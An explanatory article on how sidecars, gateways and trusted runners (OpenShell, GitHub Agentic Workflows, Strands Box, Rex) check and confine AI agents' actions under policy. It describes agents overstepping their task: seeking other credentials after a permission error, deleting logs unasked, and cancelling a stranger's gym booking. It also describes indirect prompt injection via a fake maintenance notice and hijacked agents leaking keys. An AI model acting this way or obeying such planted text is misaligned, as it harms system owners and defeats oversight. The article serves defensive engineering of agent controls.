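# Sidecars and trusted runners for executing AI agents' actions under policy

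## What are a sidecar and a trusted runner, and what problem do they answer?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, changing files or calling online services. Sidecars and trusted runners are mediators, which are programs outside the agent that check its actions before they take effect. A sidecar runs beside the agent, and the agent's outgoing requests must pass through it. A trusted runner usually sits on or near the machine the agent is acting on, and it performs the agent's actions itself, within rules the agent cannot change. Engineers use both to let an agent work on real systems without giving the model the final decision about each action.

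### An agent and a full disk

Suppose a production server's disk fills up overnight, and the engineer on duty asks an agent to find out why. The task is routine, but measuring every directory on a Linux server usually requires administrator's rights, which would also let the agent delete files. *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*, an announcement from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes the same problem in most systems for running scripts, which give a script every permission of the account it runs under, whatever the script is for. It adds that the usual safeguards, such as code review and lists of approved commands, do not work when an agent writes the code on the spot.

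The model by itself only produces text. A second program, the harness, runs the model in a loop. At each turn, the harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. The model may reply with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of these tools with named arguments. For example, it may call the "run a command" tool with a command that adds up the size of each directory. The harness runs the tool and returns the output, and the loop starts again. After four or five turns, the agent may have found that one application wrote 90 gigabytes of logs in a night. Its next message could be a report to the engineer, or it could be a command that deletes the logs, along with the only record of what went wrong. A simple harness would run that command just as it ran the earlier ones.

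Many tools now come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common protocol that agents use to find and call tools that servers offer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world. The paper argues that reads need permission too, even though their consequences differ from those of writes. A production log, for example, can hold customers' data.

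An agent can go wrong here even without an attacker. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, uses the term "intent drift" for a chain of plausible steps that leads away from the request. In one example, an agent gets a permission error and looks for other credentials instead of reporting the error. In the disk case, the agent might simply drift from "find out why" to "fix it".

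Another problem is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads steers it into actions its user did not ask for. Errico separates direct injection, where the hostile text is in the user's own message, from indirect injection, where it is in a document, web page or tool output that the user may never see. An attacker can also plant such text in a web server's log, which often records text that strangers send to the server. In Errico's example, a search tool returns results that include a fake maintenance notice about a storage problem, with an instruction to delete old temporary files. An agent already investigating a full disk would have good reason to find the notice relevant. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf.

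### Why a rule in the prompt is not enough

The engineer could write "do not delete anything" in the prompt, and a current model would usually comply. But the model receives this rule as text alongside the log lines and command output, then judges for itself whether its next action follows the rule. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) describe prompt guardrails as norms "enforced by the very entity being protected". They use the end-to-end argument, a 1984 principle of network design, to test whether an endpoint can do a job completely. They conclude that leaks should be blocked outside the agent, because an agent that others can manipulate cannot reliably block its own.

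Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) argue in *Kairos* that prompt rules and safety training make an agent less likely to follow injected instructions but give no structural guarantee. Even rare failures add up because agents work quickly, at hundreds of tool calls a minute by Errico's estimate. If an agent makes 200 calls a minute and breaks a rule once in 10,000 calls, it breaks the rule about every 50 minutes. An attacker can make this happen more often by looking for inputs on which the rule fails.

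A read-only account is a good choice for an agent that only diagnoses problems, where the system allows it, and may make a mediator unnecessary. But the engineer may then ask the agent to clear out old logs and restart the service, and ordinary permissions are often too coarse for that sort of task. Surapani and colleagues give the example of the permission to send email that a service typically grants, which carries no information about the task, the recipient or the limits on content. The engineer wants a permission closer to "delete compressed logs older than 30 days in this one directory", and something has to enforce it.

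Checking every tool call inside the harness comes closer to solving the problem, but according to Hempel and colleagues, it covers only the tools the harness declares. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the harness registers one call and does not detect what the script does to files.

### Where the two designs come from

The word "sidecar" comes from container systems. A container packages a program with what it needs to run and separates it from other programs on the same machine. Burns and Oppenheimer's 2016 paper *Design patterns for container-based distributed systems* used "sidecar" for a container that extends a main one. In their example, which has no security purpose, a web server writes logs to its local disk and a sidecar copies them to a storage cluster. Today's agent sidecar is closer to another of their patterns, the "ambassador", a container that relays traffic to and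 from the main one. In their example of this pattern, an application connects to what looks like a single cache server on its own machine, and the ambassador spreads the requests over many servers elsewhere, with no changes to the application. Adding a check to the relay gives roughly what people now mean by a sidecar for an agent.

A sidecar that guards an agent must fail closed, meaning that the agent's requests stop when the sidecar stops. Otherwise, crashing the sidecar would switch off the check. This differs from the sidecars Burns and Oppenheimer describe, where they list separate failure as a benefit because a web server can keep serving pages after the log saver has crashed.

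Sidecars went from a convenience to a security measure with the service mesh, which the trade publication TechTarget describes as a central control plane managing a distributed set of sidecar proxies. The sidecars can check which service may talk to which. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, require the code that does this checking to be verifiable and impossible to bypass. Tran and colleagues propose applying this arrangement to agents, giving each agent its own sidecar that can allow a request, remove sensitive parts, refuse it or ask the user. A control plane that the agent cannot reach supplies the rules.

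Runners, by contrast, come from build and deployment systems. A programmer submits a change, a central server queues the resulting jobs (compile, test, install), and a runner on a worker machine picks up a job, executes it and reports the result. The programmer does not need a login on the machine where the software is installed. An ordinary runner executes almost anything a job contains, and the main control is over who may submit jobs. That control is not enough when the submitter is an agent, so a trusted runner also applies a policy, meaning machine-readable rules about which actions are allowed, on what and under which conditions. The policy owner, typically whoever is responsible for the machine, writes the rules. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* combines a mediator on the path with ordinary runners. A gateway authorises each action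 under a policy, short-lived runners do the work, and the agent has no direct contact with the infrastructure.

With a trusted runner on the full server, the agent needs no account there. When the agent asks for the directory sizes, the runner measures them and replies. The runner refuses a requested deletion unless the policy permits it. A sidecar would sit at the agent's end and check the request before it left. Sidecars suit services that the policy owner does not operate, such as another company's email system, where the owner cannot install a runner. The two can also work together, one at each end.

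### The reference monitor

The standard for judging either design dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a panel the Air Force had convened. Until then, the main worry had been outsiders trying to get in, but the panel concentrated on malicious users who had legitimate access and could write and run arbitrary programs. An agent with a command line is in much the same position as such a user.

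The panel's answer was the reference monitor: the idea that something checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. Anderson attached these requirements to any mechanism that puts the idea into practice:

- It must be tamperproof, since a user who can alter the check can remove it.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Later writers call the property that every relevant action passes the check, with no way round it, complete mediation.
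- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson used Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, to show how these requirements conflict. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the confinement lapsed whenever the operating system acted for the user, as it did for input and output, so the check was not always on. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

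The size requirement is probably the hardest for today's mediators to meet. A sidecar that decrypts web traffic, parses several protocols and consults a second language model is far too complex to test exhaustively. Withstanding a round of attacks is no substitute for such testing. Anderson wrote that when a "tiger team" tries to break into a system and fails, the system's security is unknown.

### Deciding, enforcing and trusting

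Checking an action involves deciding whether to allow it and enforcing that decision, and different components can do each. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, 1999), a draft on managing network traffic, named the places where these happen the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The decision point can be a remote central service, but the enforcement point has to lie on the path of the action. On the full server, a central service might decide that the agent may not delete the logs, but that decision protects them only if the program that could delete them enforces it.

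The jobs also fail in different ways. Hempel and colleagues separate confinement, which keeps every effect inside the agent's environment until the monitor releases it, from authorization, which decides which effects to release, and they guarantee only confinement. A runner can enforce its policy perfectly and still destroy evidence if the policy permits deleting old logs and the evidence is in them. Deciders can also be fooled, and Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker may manipulate the context an agent supplies to their sidecar to get approval for something it should refuse. For the same reason, Hempel and colleagues let a language model decide only on actions the policy leaves open, and their confinement does not depend on its answers.

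The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything a guarantee depends on. NIST's glossary defines it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Configuration matters as much, because a sound runner with the wrong policy file gives the wrong protection. "Trusted" here means that security depends on the component, whether or not it deserves that trust. For a runner on the full server, the base includes the runner, its policy, the operating system beneath it and the processor. It is easy to leave out something that belongs in the base. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, includes only its decision engine, its log and the component that puts requests into a standard form. It places the tools outside the base, yet assumes that the endpoints which execute actions will enforce its decisions. Under NIST's definition,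 the part of an endpoint that enforces those decisions belongs in the base.

A threat model states what an attacker may control and what the defender takes as given. Threat models for mediators usually assume that the agent may propose any action. Hempel and colleagues assume it may be fully adversarial, attempting any operation and misleading the monitor about its purpose. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs agents in small virtual machines, treats everything inside the virtual machine as hostile, including its own helper program there. These assumptions don't imply that models are malicious. Errico says explicitly that they are not, and Surapani and colleagues call them unreliable, which is reason enough to plan for the worst. Planning for the worst agent also covers honest mistakes, task drift and injected instructions, because the mediator can handle a bad request without determining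 its cause.

The model also assumes that the mediator, its policy and its platform are sound. Hempel and colleagues assume that the host and monitor are correct and that the monitored channels are the only ones out. *Tracekit Box* trusts the host, the component that signs its records and the person who approves connections. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent may take over its virtual machine's operating system and collude with the host computer, but it still relies on the hardware, the firmware and the whole of the separate virtual machine that does the checking to stay uncompromised. It also trusts the user to choose the right policies.

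Wrongly distrusting a harmless agent loses the owner some time and convenience, but if the mediator is unsound, none of the guarantees hold, as Errico says of his own specification. The mediator is also exposed to attack, because it reads input that a hostile agent may have written and often holds credentials the agent lacks. Its soundness is an assumption that needs to be examined separately.

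## How does a sidecar check what an agent sends out?

Suppose the agent on the full server traces the 90 gigabytes of logs to a debugging option left switched on. It switches the option off in its copy of the company's code, then runs "git push" to send the change to a shared repository on GitHub using the version-control program Git. The engineer is happy for the agent to push to its own branch, a separate line of changes that colleagues can review later. But the agent should not push to main, the branch from which the company deploys its software. A sidecar between the agent and GitHub has to distinguish the two pushes from the network traffic alone.

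### The path of a request

The sidecar first has to capture the request. Whoever sets up the agent's environment makes the sidecar the only route out to the network, so programs inside go through it even if they weren't written to use a proxy.

The sidecar then translates the traffic into terms a policy can use, usually a named action on a named resource, such as "push" on "the billing repository". If the translation is wrong, the sidecar may approve one action while the server carries out another. OpenShell, NVIDIA's agent runtime, guards against one such mismatch. According to *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the host named in an HTTP request must match the host at the other end of the connection.

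The sidecar also needs to know who is making the request. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the permission, the context of the session and the evidence of where the request came from. The traffic normally contains only the operation, target and arguments. If each agent has its own sidecar, the connection shows which agent sent the request, and the sidecar's configuration can name the user and the task. A gateway shared by many agents needs some proof of identity instead. AWS IAM for Agents, covered in ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Identity alone does not establish permission, because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

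The sidecar now compares the action, resource and caller with the policy. Some checks have to come after this one. For example, a host name that the policy allows may point to a machine on the company's internal network, so OpenShell looks up the address after the policy check and refuses internal destinations that the policy does not declare.

If the sidecar refuses the request, the agent gets an error. OpenShell returns HTTP 403 ("forbidden") with a description of the violation, and the harness passes this to the model like any other tool output. A clear reason gives the agent a chance to change its plan. If the connection hung instead, the agent would probably retry or look for another way to send the request.

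If the sidecar forwards the request, the reply comes back through it, and the sidecar can remove material the agent should not receive. This works best for material with a fixed pattern, such as card numbers. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes similar filters that its system for running agents in automated jobs applies to text from users before the agent starts. They replace links to unapproved domains with "(redacted)", strip control characters and cut the text off at half a megabyte or 65,000 lines. A plain English sentence asking the agent to delete something would pass through all of them. Finally, the sidecar logs the request, the decision and the outcome.

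### A git push at three levels

When Git pushes to GitHub over HTTPS, it opens an encrypted connection to github.com on port 443. A sidecar can usually read the host name, the port and the amount of data without decrypting anything, and it may be able to find out which program opened the connection. That is enough to block connections to unknown hosts. But downloading a public library, pushing to main and uploading the company's customer list to a stranger's repository all use the same host and port, so a rule at this level has to allow all of them or none.

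Inside the encryption, the push is a short series of HTTP requests. Git gets a list of the repository's branches, then sends its changes in a POST request. The address of that request contains the repository's owner and name and the term "git-receive-pack". For a download, the term is "git-upload-pack". A sidecar that can read addresses can therefore allow downloads from anywhere but pushes to only one repository, which would stop the upload of the customer list. It cannot protect the main branch, because the address doesn't include the branch.

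The branch's name is in the body of the POST request, which uses Git's own format. For each branch that the push changes, the body has a line with the identifier of the branch's latest commit (a saved set of changes) before the push, the identifier of the new one and the branch's full name, such as "refs/heads/main". The commits themselves follow in compressed form. A sidecar that parses this format can refuse the push to main, but it must read every line because one push can change several branches.

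Even at this level, the sidecar needs the repository's history to tell a forced push, which can discard colleagues' commits, from an ordinary push, because the two look the same in this format. To search the pushed files for passwords, the sidecar would have to unpack them, and Git may send some only as differences from files the sidecar does not have.

The sidecar's work depends on the protocol. An MCP tool call for the same job typically gives the repository and branch as named arguments. GraphQL, a query language that many web services use, often has a single address for every operation, so a sidecar must parse the request body even to tell a read from a deletion. OpenShell can parse the body, but some clients send only a short code for a query stored on the server. NVIDIA recommends refusing such requests unless the policy owner keeps a trusted list of what the codes stand for. Git can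 also push over SSH, a different encrypted protocol, in which case a sidecar built for web traffic can check only the connection. The simplest remedy is to block SSH and have the agent use HTTPS.

### Reading encrypted traffic

TLS, the encryption under HTTPS, is designed to keep anything between the two ends of a connection from reading the traffic, so a sidecar that has to read the address or the body must become one of the ends. When Git tries to connect to github.com, the sidecar answers in GitHub's place and presents a certificate for that name. Git encrypts its request to the sidecar, which decrypts and checks it, then opens a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub. The sidecar has to verify GitHub's certificate on this second connection, because Git no longer can.

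Git would normally reject the sidecar's certificate, since no authority on its list of trusted authorities has signed it. Whoever sets up the environment must add the sidecar's own certificate authority to that list and to the separate lists that other programs keep. OpenShell creates a new authority for each sandbox and registers it through separate settings for Node.js, Deno, OpenSSL, curl, Git and a common Python library. A program that uses none of these may fail to connect. The lists also need protection from the agent, and NVIDIA warns that making system folders writable would let an agent change them.

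The sidecar cannot decrypt some traffic this way. If a server requires a certificate from the client, the sidecar cannot present it without the client's private key. OpenShell lets the policy owner exempt such a destination from decryption, but the sidecar then relays the contents unread, and the owner can restrict that traffic only by host. Decryption also leaves the private code and customer data that the agent sends readable inside the sidecar, so an attacker who takes over the sidecar can read them.

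### OpenShell: a runtime, a supervisor and a gateway

OpenShell's sandbox runtime starts the agent with limited access to files and system functions. When a program in the sandbox tries to connect somewhere, the runtime passes the request over a private channel to the supervisor, which applies the policy and sends allowed traffic on. Each sandbox has one supervisor, while the gateway manages the policies of many sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the gateway can give teams on shared infrastructure separate permissions and access to services.

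For the git push, the supervisor checks the host, the port and the program that opened the connection. OpenShell records a fingerprint of the program's file on first use and refuses later connections if the file has changed. A rule can therefore let Git reach github.com while blocking a script the agent just wrote. Red Hat, a software company that works with NVIDIA on OpenShell, gives the example of a rule that lets the agent's runtime, but no other process in the sandbox, reach GitHub's interface. The owner has to choose the program carefully, because a rule can also cover everything that program starts. A rule that names a general launcher such as the shell covers most of what a coding agent does.

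By default, the supervisor decrypts the traffic but applies no rules to individual requests, so once github.com is on the list, the agent can send any request there. The policy owner has to switch on request rules for that host. Even then, the rules only log violations until the owner changes their mode from "audit" to "enforce". Under a read-only policy in audit mode, the push still goes through. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to find out which rules would break legitimate work. That is sensible for a trial, but if a team never switches to "enforce", forbidden pushes will be logged but not blocked.

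When enforcement is on, OpenShell's supervisor can allow a read and block a write through the same interface. NVIDIA's list of formats that OpenShell can check in detail includes HTTP, WebSocket, GraphQL and MCP, but not Git's format. OpenShell could therefore restrict pushes to one repository, but a rule about the main branch would have to be enforced elsewhere.

If the agent tries to connect to a host that is not in the policy, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows it to a human operator, who can approve it. An approval lasts as long as the sandbox, so a host the operator approved for one download stays open for later uploads.

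In the May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. By November, NVIDIA had moved the supervisor outside the agent's workload, which puts another barrier between a hostile program and the check. In the May version, a supervisor that loses contact with the gateway keeps the last settings that worked. The agent can keep working through an outage, but a permission that the owner withdraws during that time stays in effect until contact returns.

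### GitHub Agentic Workflows: three trusted containers

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents as automated jobs on a repository, for example to fix documentation or write tests overnight. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the parts of an ordinary job share one virtual machine, where keys are stored in settings and files that every process can read. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could find those keys and post them in a public comment. GitHub therefore gives the agent its own container and adds three trusted containers around it, each handling a different kind of traffic.

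The firewall compares each destination in the agent's web traffic with a list of allowed domains. The API proxy takes requests to the language model and adds the API key, which the agent never holds. Tool calls go to the MCP gateway, which starts the MCP servers in separate containers and is the only component with access to their credentials. The configuration lists the tools each server may offer. In GitHub's example, the agent can read issues, list commits and search code, but cannot delete a repository.

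A tool call passes through two of these containers, the firewall and the MCP gateway. The agent connects to the gateway through the firewall, so the gateway's address has to be on the list of allowed domains. The firewall checks only that address. The gateway handles the call itself, including the tool's name, and passes it to the right server, so the firewall does not need to parse tool calls.

GitHub warns against treating the API proxy as a check on who is calling, because it does not stop other code in the agent's container from using it. A script the agent downloaded could send its own requests to the model through the proxy at the owner's expense.

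The git push would probably get past the firewall, since GitHub's domains are allowed by default, but it would fail at the repository because the agent's job has read-only permissions. The agent instead submits its changes for a later job to check and apply.

Among the trusted containers, the firewall logs destinations, the proxy logs model requests and the gateway logs tool calls. An investigator can combine these logs to reconstruct what happened. Preventing a harmful combination of actions is harder, because the firewall's decisions would have to depend on what the agent had just read through the gateway. GitHub notes that wherever it can observe communication, it can also control it, and it plans to add policies that work across MCP servers.

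### Strands Box: four checkpoints with one history

AWS released Strands Box, an operating-system sandbox, in late 2026 as a preview for Macs with Apple processors. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes the sandbox's four checkpoints: an interpreter for shell commands, an interpreter for Python code, a broker for calls to MCP servers, and a gateway for network traffic. All four submit actions to the same policy engine, which refuses any action that no rule permits, and all four write to a shared record of events.

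Interpreters can serve as checkpoints for scripts. A harness hands over a script as a single tool call, but an interpreter runs it step by step and can check the steps. Strands, the open-source project that includes the sandbox, also offers a separate shell that works this way. The shell has its own versions of dozens of standard commands, which run without starting other programs and can reach only the files and addresses the owner has declared.

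Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, wrote the company's post on the design. In it, he writes that the sandbox is meant to guarantee that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box" (quoted in Help Net Security). He had argued for a single controlled exit months earlier in *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026).

The shared history allows rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions, which a single request doesn't show. A sample policy from Strands, written in AWS's rule language Dogwood, stops the agent from running "git push" unless the project's tests have passed within the last hour. Another rule can block web requests after the agent has read a folder of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. In AWS's walkthrough, an agent may post to the messaging service Slack three times in ten minutes. The fourth attempt gets a refusal that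 names the rule, so the agent can wait.

The sample rule on pushes also shows how much a rule's effect depends on its wording. It requires a successful test in the past hour, but it doesn't require that the code be unchanged since the test. It matches "push" only directly after "git", although Git accepts the same command in other forms. A bare "git push" doesn't name a branch, because Git takes the branch from the repository's settings, so the command contains no text that the shell interpreter could check against a rule about main.

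The history also omits reads and writes in any folder the agent can access directly, because they never reach the policy engine. The operating system enforces only the folder's boundary. If the customer data were in such a folder, the rule against later web requests would never trigger. The owner has to leave that folder off the direct-access list so that the agent goes through an interpreter to reach it.

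Using four checkpoints also means trusting more code, including two interpreters and the programs that decode network protocols. Brooker acknowledges that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug here could let an action bypass the policy. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it heavily. That lowers the risk, but the code is still far from the small, fully analysable monitor that Anderson asked for in 1972.

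### Other places for the check

A check can also run in the harness, in a wrapper around a single tool, in a central gateway, in the operating system or in the service that receives the request. Surapani and colleagues trace one refused tool call from the user's instruction to the audit record and show that the outcome depends on where the policy is enforced.

| Place | What it can check | What it misses | If it fails |
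|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Each declared tool call, alongside the user's request and the conversation | What a script does once it is running | Whoever controls the harness can skip the check |
| Tool wrapper | One tool's arguments, alongside the application's own data | Every tool that has no wrapper | That tool loses its protection and the others keep theirs |
| Sidecar | One agent's network traffic, as far as it can decrypt and parse it | Changes to local files, and usually the reason for a request | One agent stops, or an attacker gets its traffic and credentials |
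| Central gateway | Requests from many agents, including their combined total | The local program behind a request, and traffic that takes another route | Many agents stop, or an attacker gets access to all their services |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections on one machine | The meaning of a request, such as its repository or branch | Other checks on the same machine may fail with it |
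| Target service | The final operation, alongside the service's own records | The user's task and the agent's actions elsewhere | Other callers may get in as well as the agent |

The harness has the most context, so it is a good place to catch unintentional mistakes, but it should not be the only check because the agent may be able to interfere with it. In the summary of a talk at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, the agent runs inside a virtual machine and the controls sit outside it. Organisations will also run several harnesses, and an outside control can cover them all.

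Despite their narrow reach, wrappers can use the application's own data to decide whether to allow an action. Arcjet's *AI agent security*, from a company that sells such checks, argues that this decision belongs in the application, immediately before the action takes effect. A sidecar can establish that the agent may contact the email service, but the application also has the customer's record, so it can check whether this message should go to this person. Gateways can also lack this kind of detail. AWS gives the example of an agent that answers a question about a group of patients through a tool connected to a clinical database. The agent has permission to use the tool and the gateway logs the call, but neither determines which patients' records the tool may return.

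The choice between a sidecar and a central gateway is easier to change than it used to be. AWS Greenlight, a service in preview since December 2026, can send the same approved policy to a central gateway or to Strands Box, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). A gateway suits company-wide spending limits because it can add up the requests of all the agents that use it. A sidecar can more easily identify the program behind a request, and its failure affects fewer agents.

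Either one covers only the parts of the agent whose traffic passes through it. Red Hat studied more than 20 sandboxing products and found that some enclose the whole agent, some all the tools and code while the model's loop runs elsewhere, and some only the code the agent writes. In the last arrangement, the agent keeps its credentials and direct access to services, so most of its tool calls bypass the check. Red Hat considers this a reasonable start but advises companies to move on from it for agents with access to production systems.

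### Leaving it to the target service

A possibly simpler alternative to a sidecar is to let GitHub, the database or the email service decide what to allow, as they already do for people. *Sandboxing AI Agents*, by the deployment software company Octopus Deploy, argues for this approach with shared agents, which an organisation builds for a specific task and runs centrally. It says these agents' tools are ordinary web services that existing access policies can secure, so the idea of a sandbox adds little. It makes an exception for agents on a developer's own computer, which have broad access to files, commands and personal credentials.

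The argument is strong because a service can check a request regardless of the route it took, and it has the records needed to interpret the request. A mediator has to work out what the request means from outside the service, and each new parser is another source of mistakes.

However, it assumes that the service has a proper check. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, cites an Australian news report from August 2026 about an agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation without being told to. The booking system did not check who owned a reservation before cancelling it. A person using the gym's app would probably never have discovered this, but the agent called the interface directly and tried the cancellation. A sidecar would have stopped it only if its policy limited the agent to its user's own bookings or banned cancellations. The user could have set either rule without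 waiting for the gym to fix its system.

Even a well-run service usually lets an agent on an employee's account do everything the employee may do, whatever the task. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, wrote in November 2026 that an agent should inherit at most the permissions of the employee it works for, and he expects many jobs to need less, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). Some services can issue narrower credentials for a single task, which works well where it is available. But no service can apply a rule that depends on what the agent has just read from another company's system, whereas a mediator can if both the read and the request to the service pass through it. In the same article, Madelein van der Hout of the research firm Forrester cautions that large companies will have agents on many clouds and platforms, each with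 its own controls, and doubts that the industry has fully solved how to govern them together.

The target service is the best place to enforce a rule against pushing to main. GitHub can protect a branch so that it rejects direct pushes over either HTTPS or SSH, and it has the commit history needed to recognise a forced push. The mediator then has to keep the agent from switching that protection off. GitHub's example configuration for its MCP gateway blocks the tool that changes branch protection, along with the one that deletes repositories.

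## How does a trusted runner carry out an agent's action on a remote machine?

A company that owns the full server can put a mediator on the machine itself. AWS built Trusted Remote Execution (Rex) for this purpose and released it as open-source software on May 4, 2026 (Freestone, 2026, *AWS Rex Is a Big Step for Agentic AI Security*). The agent sends a script, and Rex runs it on the server, checking each operation against a policy that the machine's owner wrote. Other designs split up this work using a queue, a later job or a gateway, which changes how closely the owner can control an action.

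### Rex: a check before every operation

Suppose the agent has found the oversized log, which belongs to the billing application, but not yet the reason for its size. It writes a script that checks the free space, reads the application's settings and deletes the log, although the engineer only asked for the cause:

```
let disks = df();
info(`Space: ${disks}`);

let settings = cat("/etc/billing/app.conf");
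info(settings);

rm("/var/log/billing/debug.log");
```

The script is written in Rhai, a small language for embedding in larger programs. Rhai has no built-in functions for opening files, starting programs or using the network, so a script can do these things only through functions that the surrounding program supplies. Rex supplies functions such as df, cat and rm, and each one checks the policy before calling the operating system.

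When the script calls cat, Rex asks its policy engine, Cedar, whether the script may open and read the settings file. The policy permits reading in that folder, so Rex reads the file and the script prints the contents, which show that debugging is on. When the script calls rm, the action is "delete" and the resource is the log file. No rule permits this, and Rex denies by default, as Trusted Remote Execution's *Getting Started* explains. The function returns an error without making the system call:

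```
error: Permission denied:
  file_system::Action::"delete" on /var/log/billing/debug.log
```

The agent gets this error along with the rest of the output. AWS expects agents to reason about such errors and adjust. Here, the agent should report the debugging option to the engineer and ask whether it may delete the log. A less careful agent might try to empty the file instead, but this policy doesn't permit that either, because emptying a file is a write.

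Trusted Remote Execution's *AI Agent Sandbox* gives a similar example. A user asks which files are in a folder and how much disk space is in use, and the agent answers with a short script that calls `ls` and `df`. The user then asks the agent to clear old temporary files. The agent's next script tries to delete `/etc/passwd`, which lists Linux user accounts, and Cedar denies the deletion.

The check runs at the moment of the call, so the arguments already have their final values. Even if a script assembles the log's path from fragments or deletes files inside a loop, Cedar receives the action "delete" and the full path for each deletion. The sample Strands rule about "git push", by contrast, depends on how the agent words the command.

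A path inside the log folder can still lead to a file outside it if the path contains a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. Rex checks both the link and its target. Someone could also swap the file between the check and the operation. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* reports that Rex reduces this risk by using file descriptors instead of paths where possible. A file descriptor refers to a file that is already open, and it keeps referring to that file even if someone puts a different one at the same path.

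Rex also has functions for network tools such as curl and dig, for processes, and for systemctl, the Linux command that manages services. These cover the engineer's likely next request, to clear out old logs and restart the application. Rex checks the restart request, but the application itself then runs outside Rex. Rex cannot run existing shell scripts until someone rewrites them in Rhai. For people who want to type familiar commands such as ls and grep, the project suggests a shell that translates each one.

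A refusal does not undo the operations before it. In Trusted Remote Execution's *Scripts that can only do what you allow*, a script reads a file, prints its contents and then fails when it tries to write to the same file. That failure is harmless because the script has changed nothing. But if a script deletes old logs and is then refused permission to restart the application, the job is half done, and the agent has to work out from the output how far the script got.

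Freestone calls Rex a real achievement but argues that it leaves the most important data-security problem untouched. The disk case shows one gap. If Rex allows the script to read the settings file, the contents go back to the agent, including any database password in the file. The policy owner can exclude that file, or put a sidecar at the agent's end to limit where the agent can send what it has read.

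### Getting the script and the policy to the server

Rex treats scripts from people and agents alike, because Cedar checks a script's operations regardless of who wrote it. A company can therefore use Rex for both. But something other than the agent has to choose the policy for each job, or the agent could write its own permissions.

Trusted Remote Execution's *Ideas* traces this separation of script and policy to large companies, where the team running a script often doesn't own the service it runs on. The service's owner maintains the policy, and teams can change their scripts at any time. The project describes two ways to bring the script and policy together on the server.

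The first uses AWS Systems Manager (SSM), a service that sends commands to machines without opening them to incoming connections. The commands come from an SSM document, a stored list of steps with blanks for the caller to fill in. Trusted Remote Execution's *Remote Execution via SSM* gives a sample document, Rex-RO, for read-only access. It contains the complete Cedar policy, and its only blank is for the script. When the agent calls it, the server saves the policy and the script as two files and starts Rex with both.

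IAM, the AWS system for account permissions, controls which documents a caller may use. In the sample, the caller can use Rex-RO but not Rex-RW, which also permits writing. If the engineer wants the agent to clear old logs, the policy owner can create another document that permits deletion only in the log folder and let the agent's account call it. The account must not be able to edit these documents or call a general-purpose document that runs any shell command, since either would let the agent bypass the Cedar policy.

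The sample document needs some work before a company uses it in production. A shell handles the agent's text before Rex does, so the policy owner must ensure that the shell treats all of it as data, for instance by accepting scripts only in an encoded form. The document also saves the policy under a fixed file name. If Rex-RW used the same name, two jobs running at once could pick up each other's policy.

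The second way needs no cloud service. In Trusted Remote Execution's *Remote Execution via PKI*, the policy owner has a private signing key, and each server has the matching public key. The owner's signing system packs a script and a policy into a bundle and signs it. The server verifies the signature before it unpacks the bundle and starts Rex, and rejects the bundle if the signature is invalid. Since the signature covers both files, nobody can swap in a looser policy on the way. The bundle can therefore travel over SSH, through a message queue or on a USB stick.

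The two methods differ most in how often the owner has to make a decision. With SSM, the owner approves a policy once and the agent can send any number of scripts under it, while signed bundles require a new signature for each new script. An agent investigating a full disk may write five scripts in five minutes, and few companies would have someone available to read them all. The owner can have the signing system attach a standard policy and sign every bundle automatically, which gives roughly the same protection as the SSM document. Or the system can automatically sign only read-only bundles and hold the rest for a person to review.

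The signing system may also accept a policy that the caller proposes. If it does, it must review the policy at least as carefully as the script, because Rex will enforce whatever policy the bundle contains.

### Claude Managed Agents: a worker that claims sessions

Anthropic runs agents for customers in a service called Claude Managed Agents. The harness and the model run on Anthropic's side. By default the tools do too, but Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a public beta of self-hosted sandboxes, which run the tools on the customer's machines or with a hosting company the customer chooses.

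Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a worker, a program that the customer starts and that repeatedly checks a queue at Anthropic for work. Each item in the queue is a whole agent session. The worker claims a session and downloads the files the agent needs. Whenever Claude requests a tool call, the worker runs it locally and posts the result back, and Claude decides what to do next. If no worker is connected, the session waits. The worker opens all the connections itself, so the customer's firewall can stay closed to incoming traffic.

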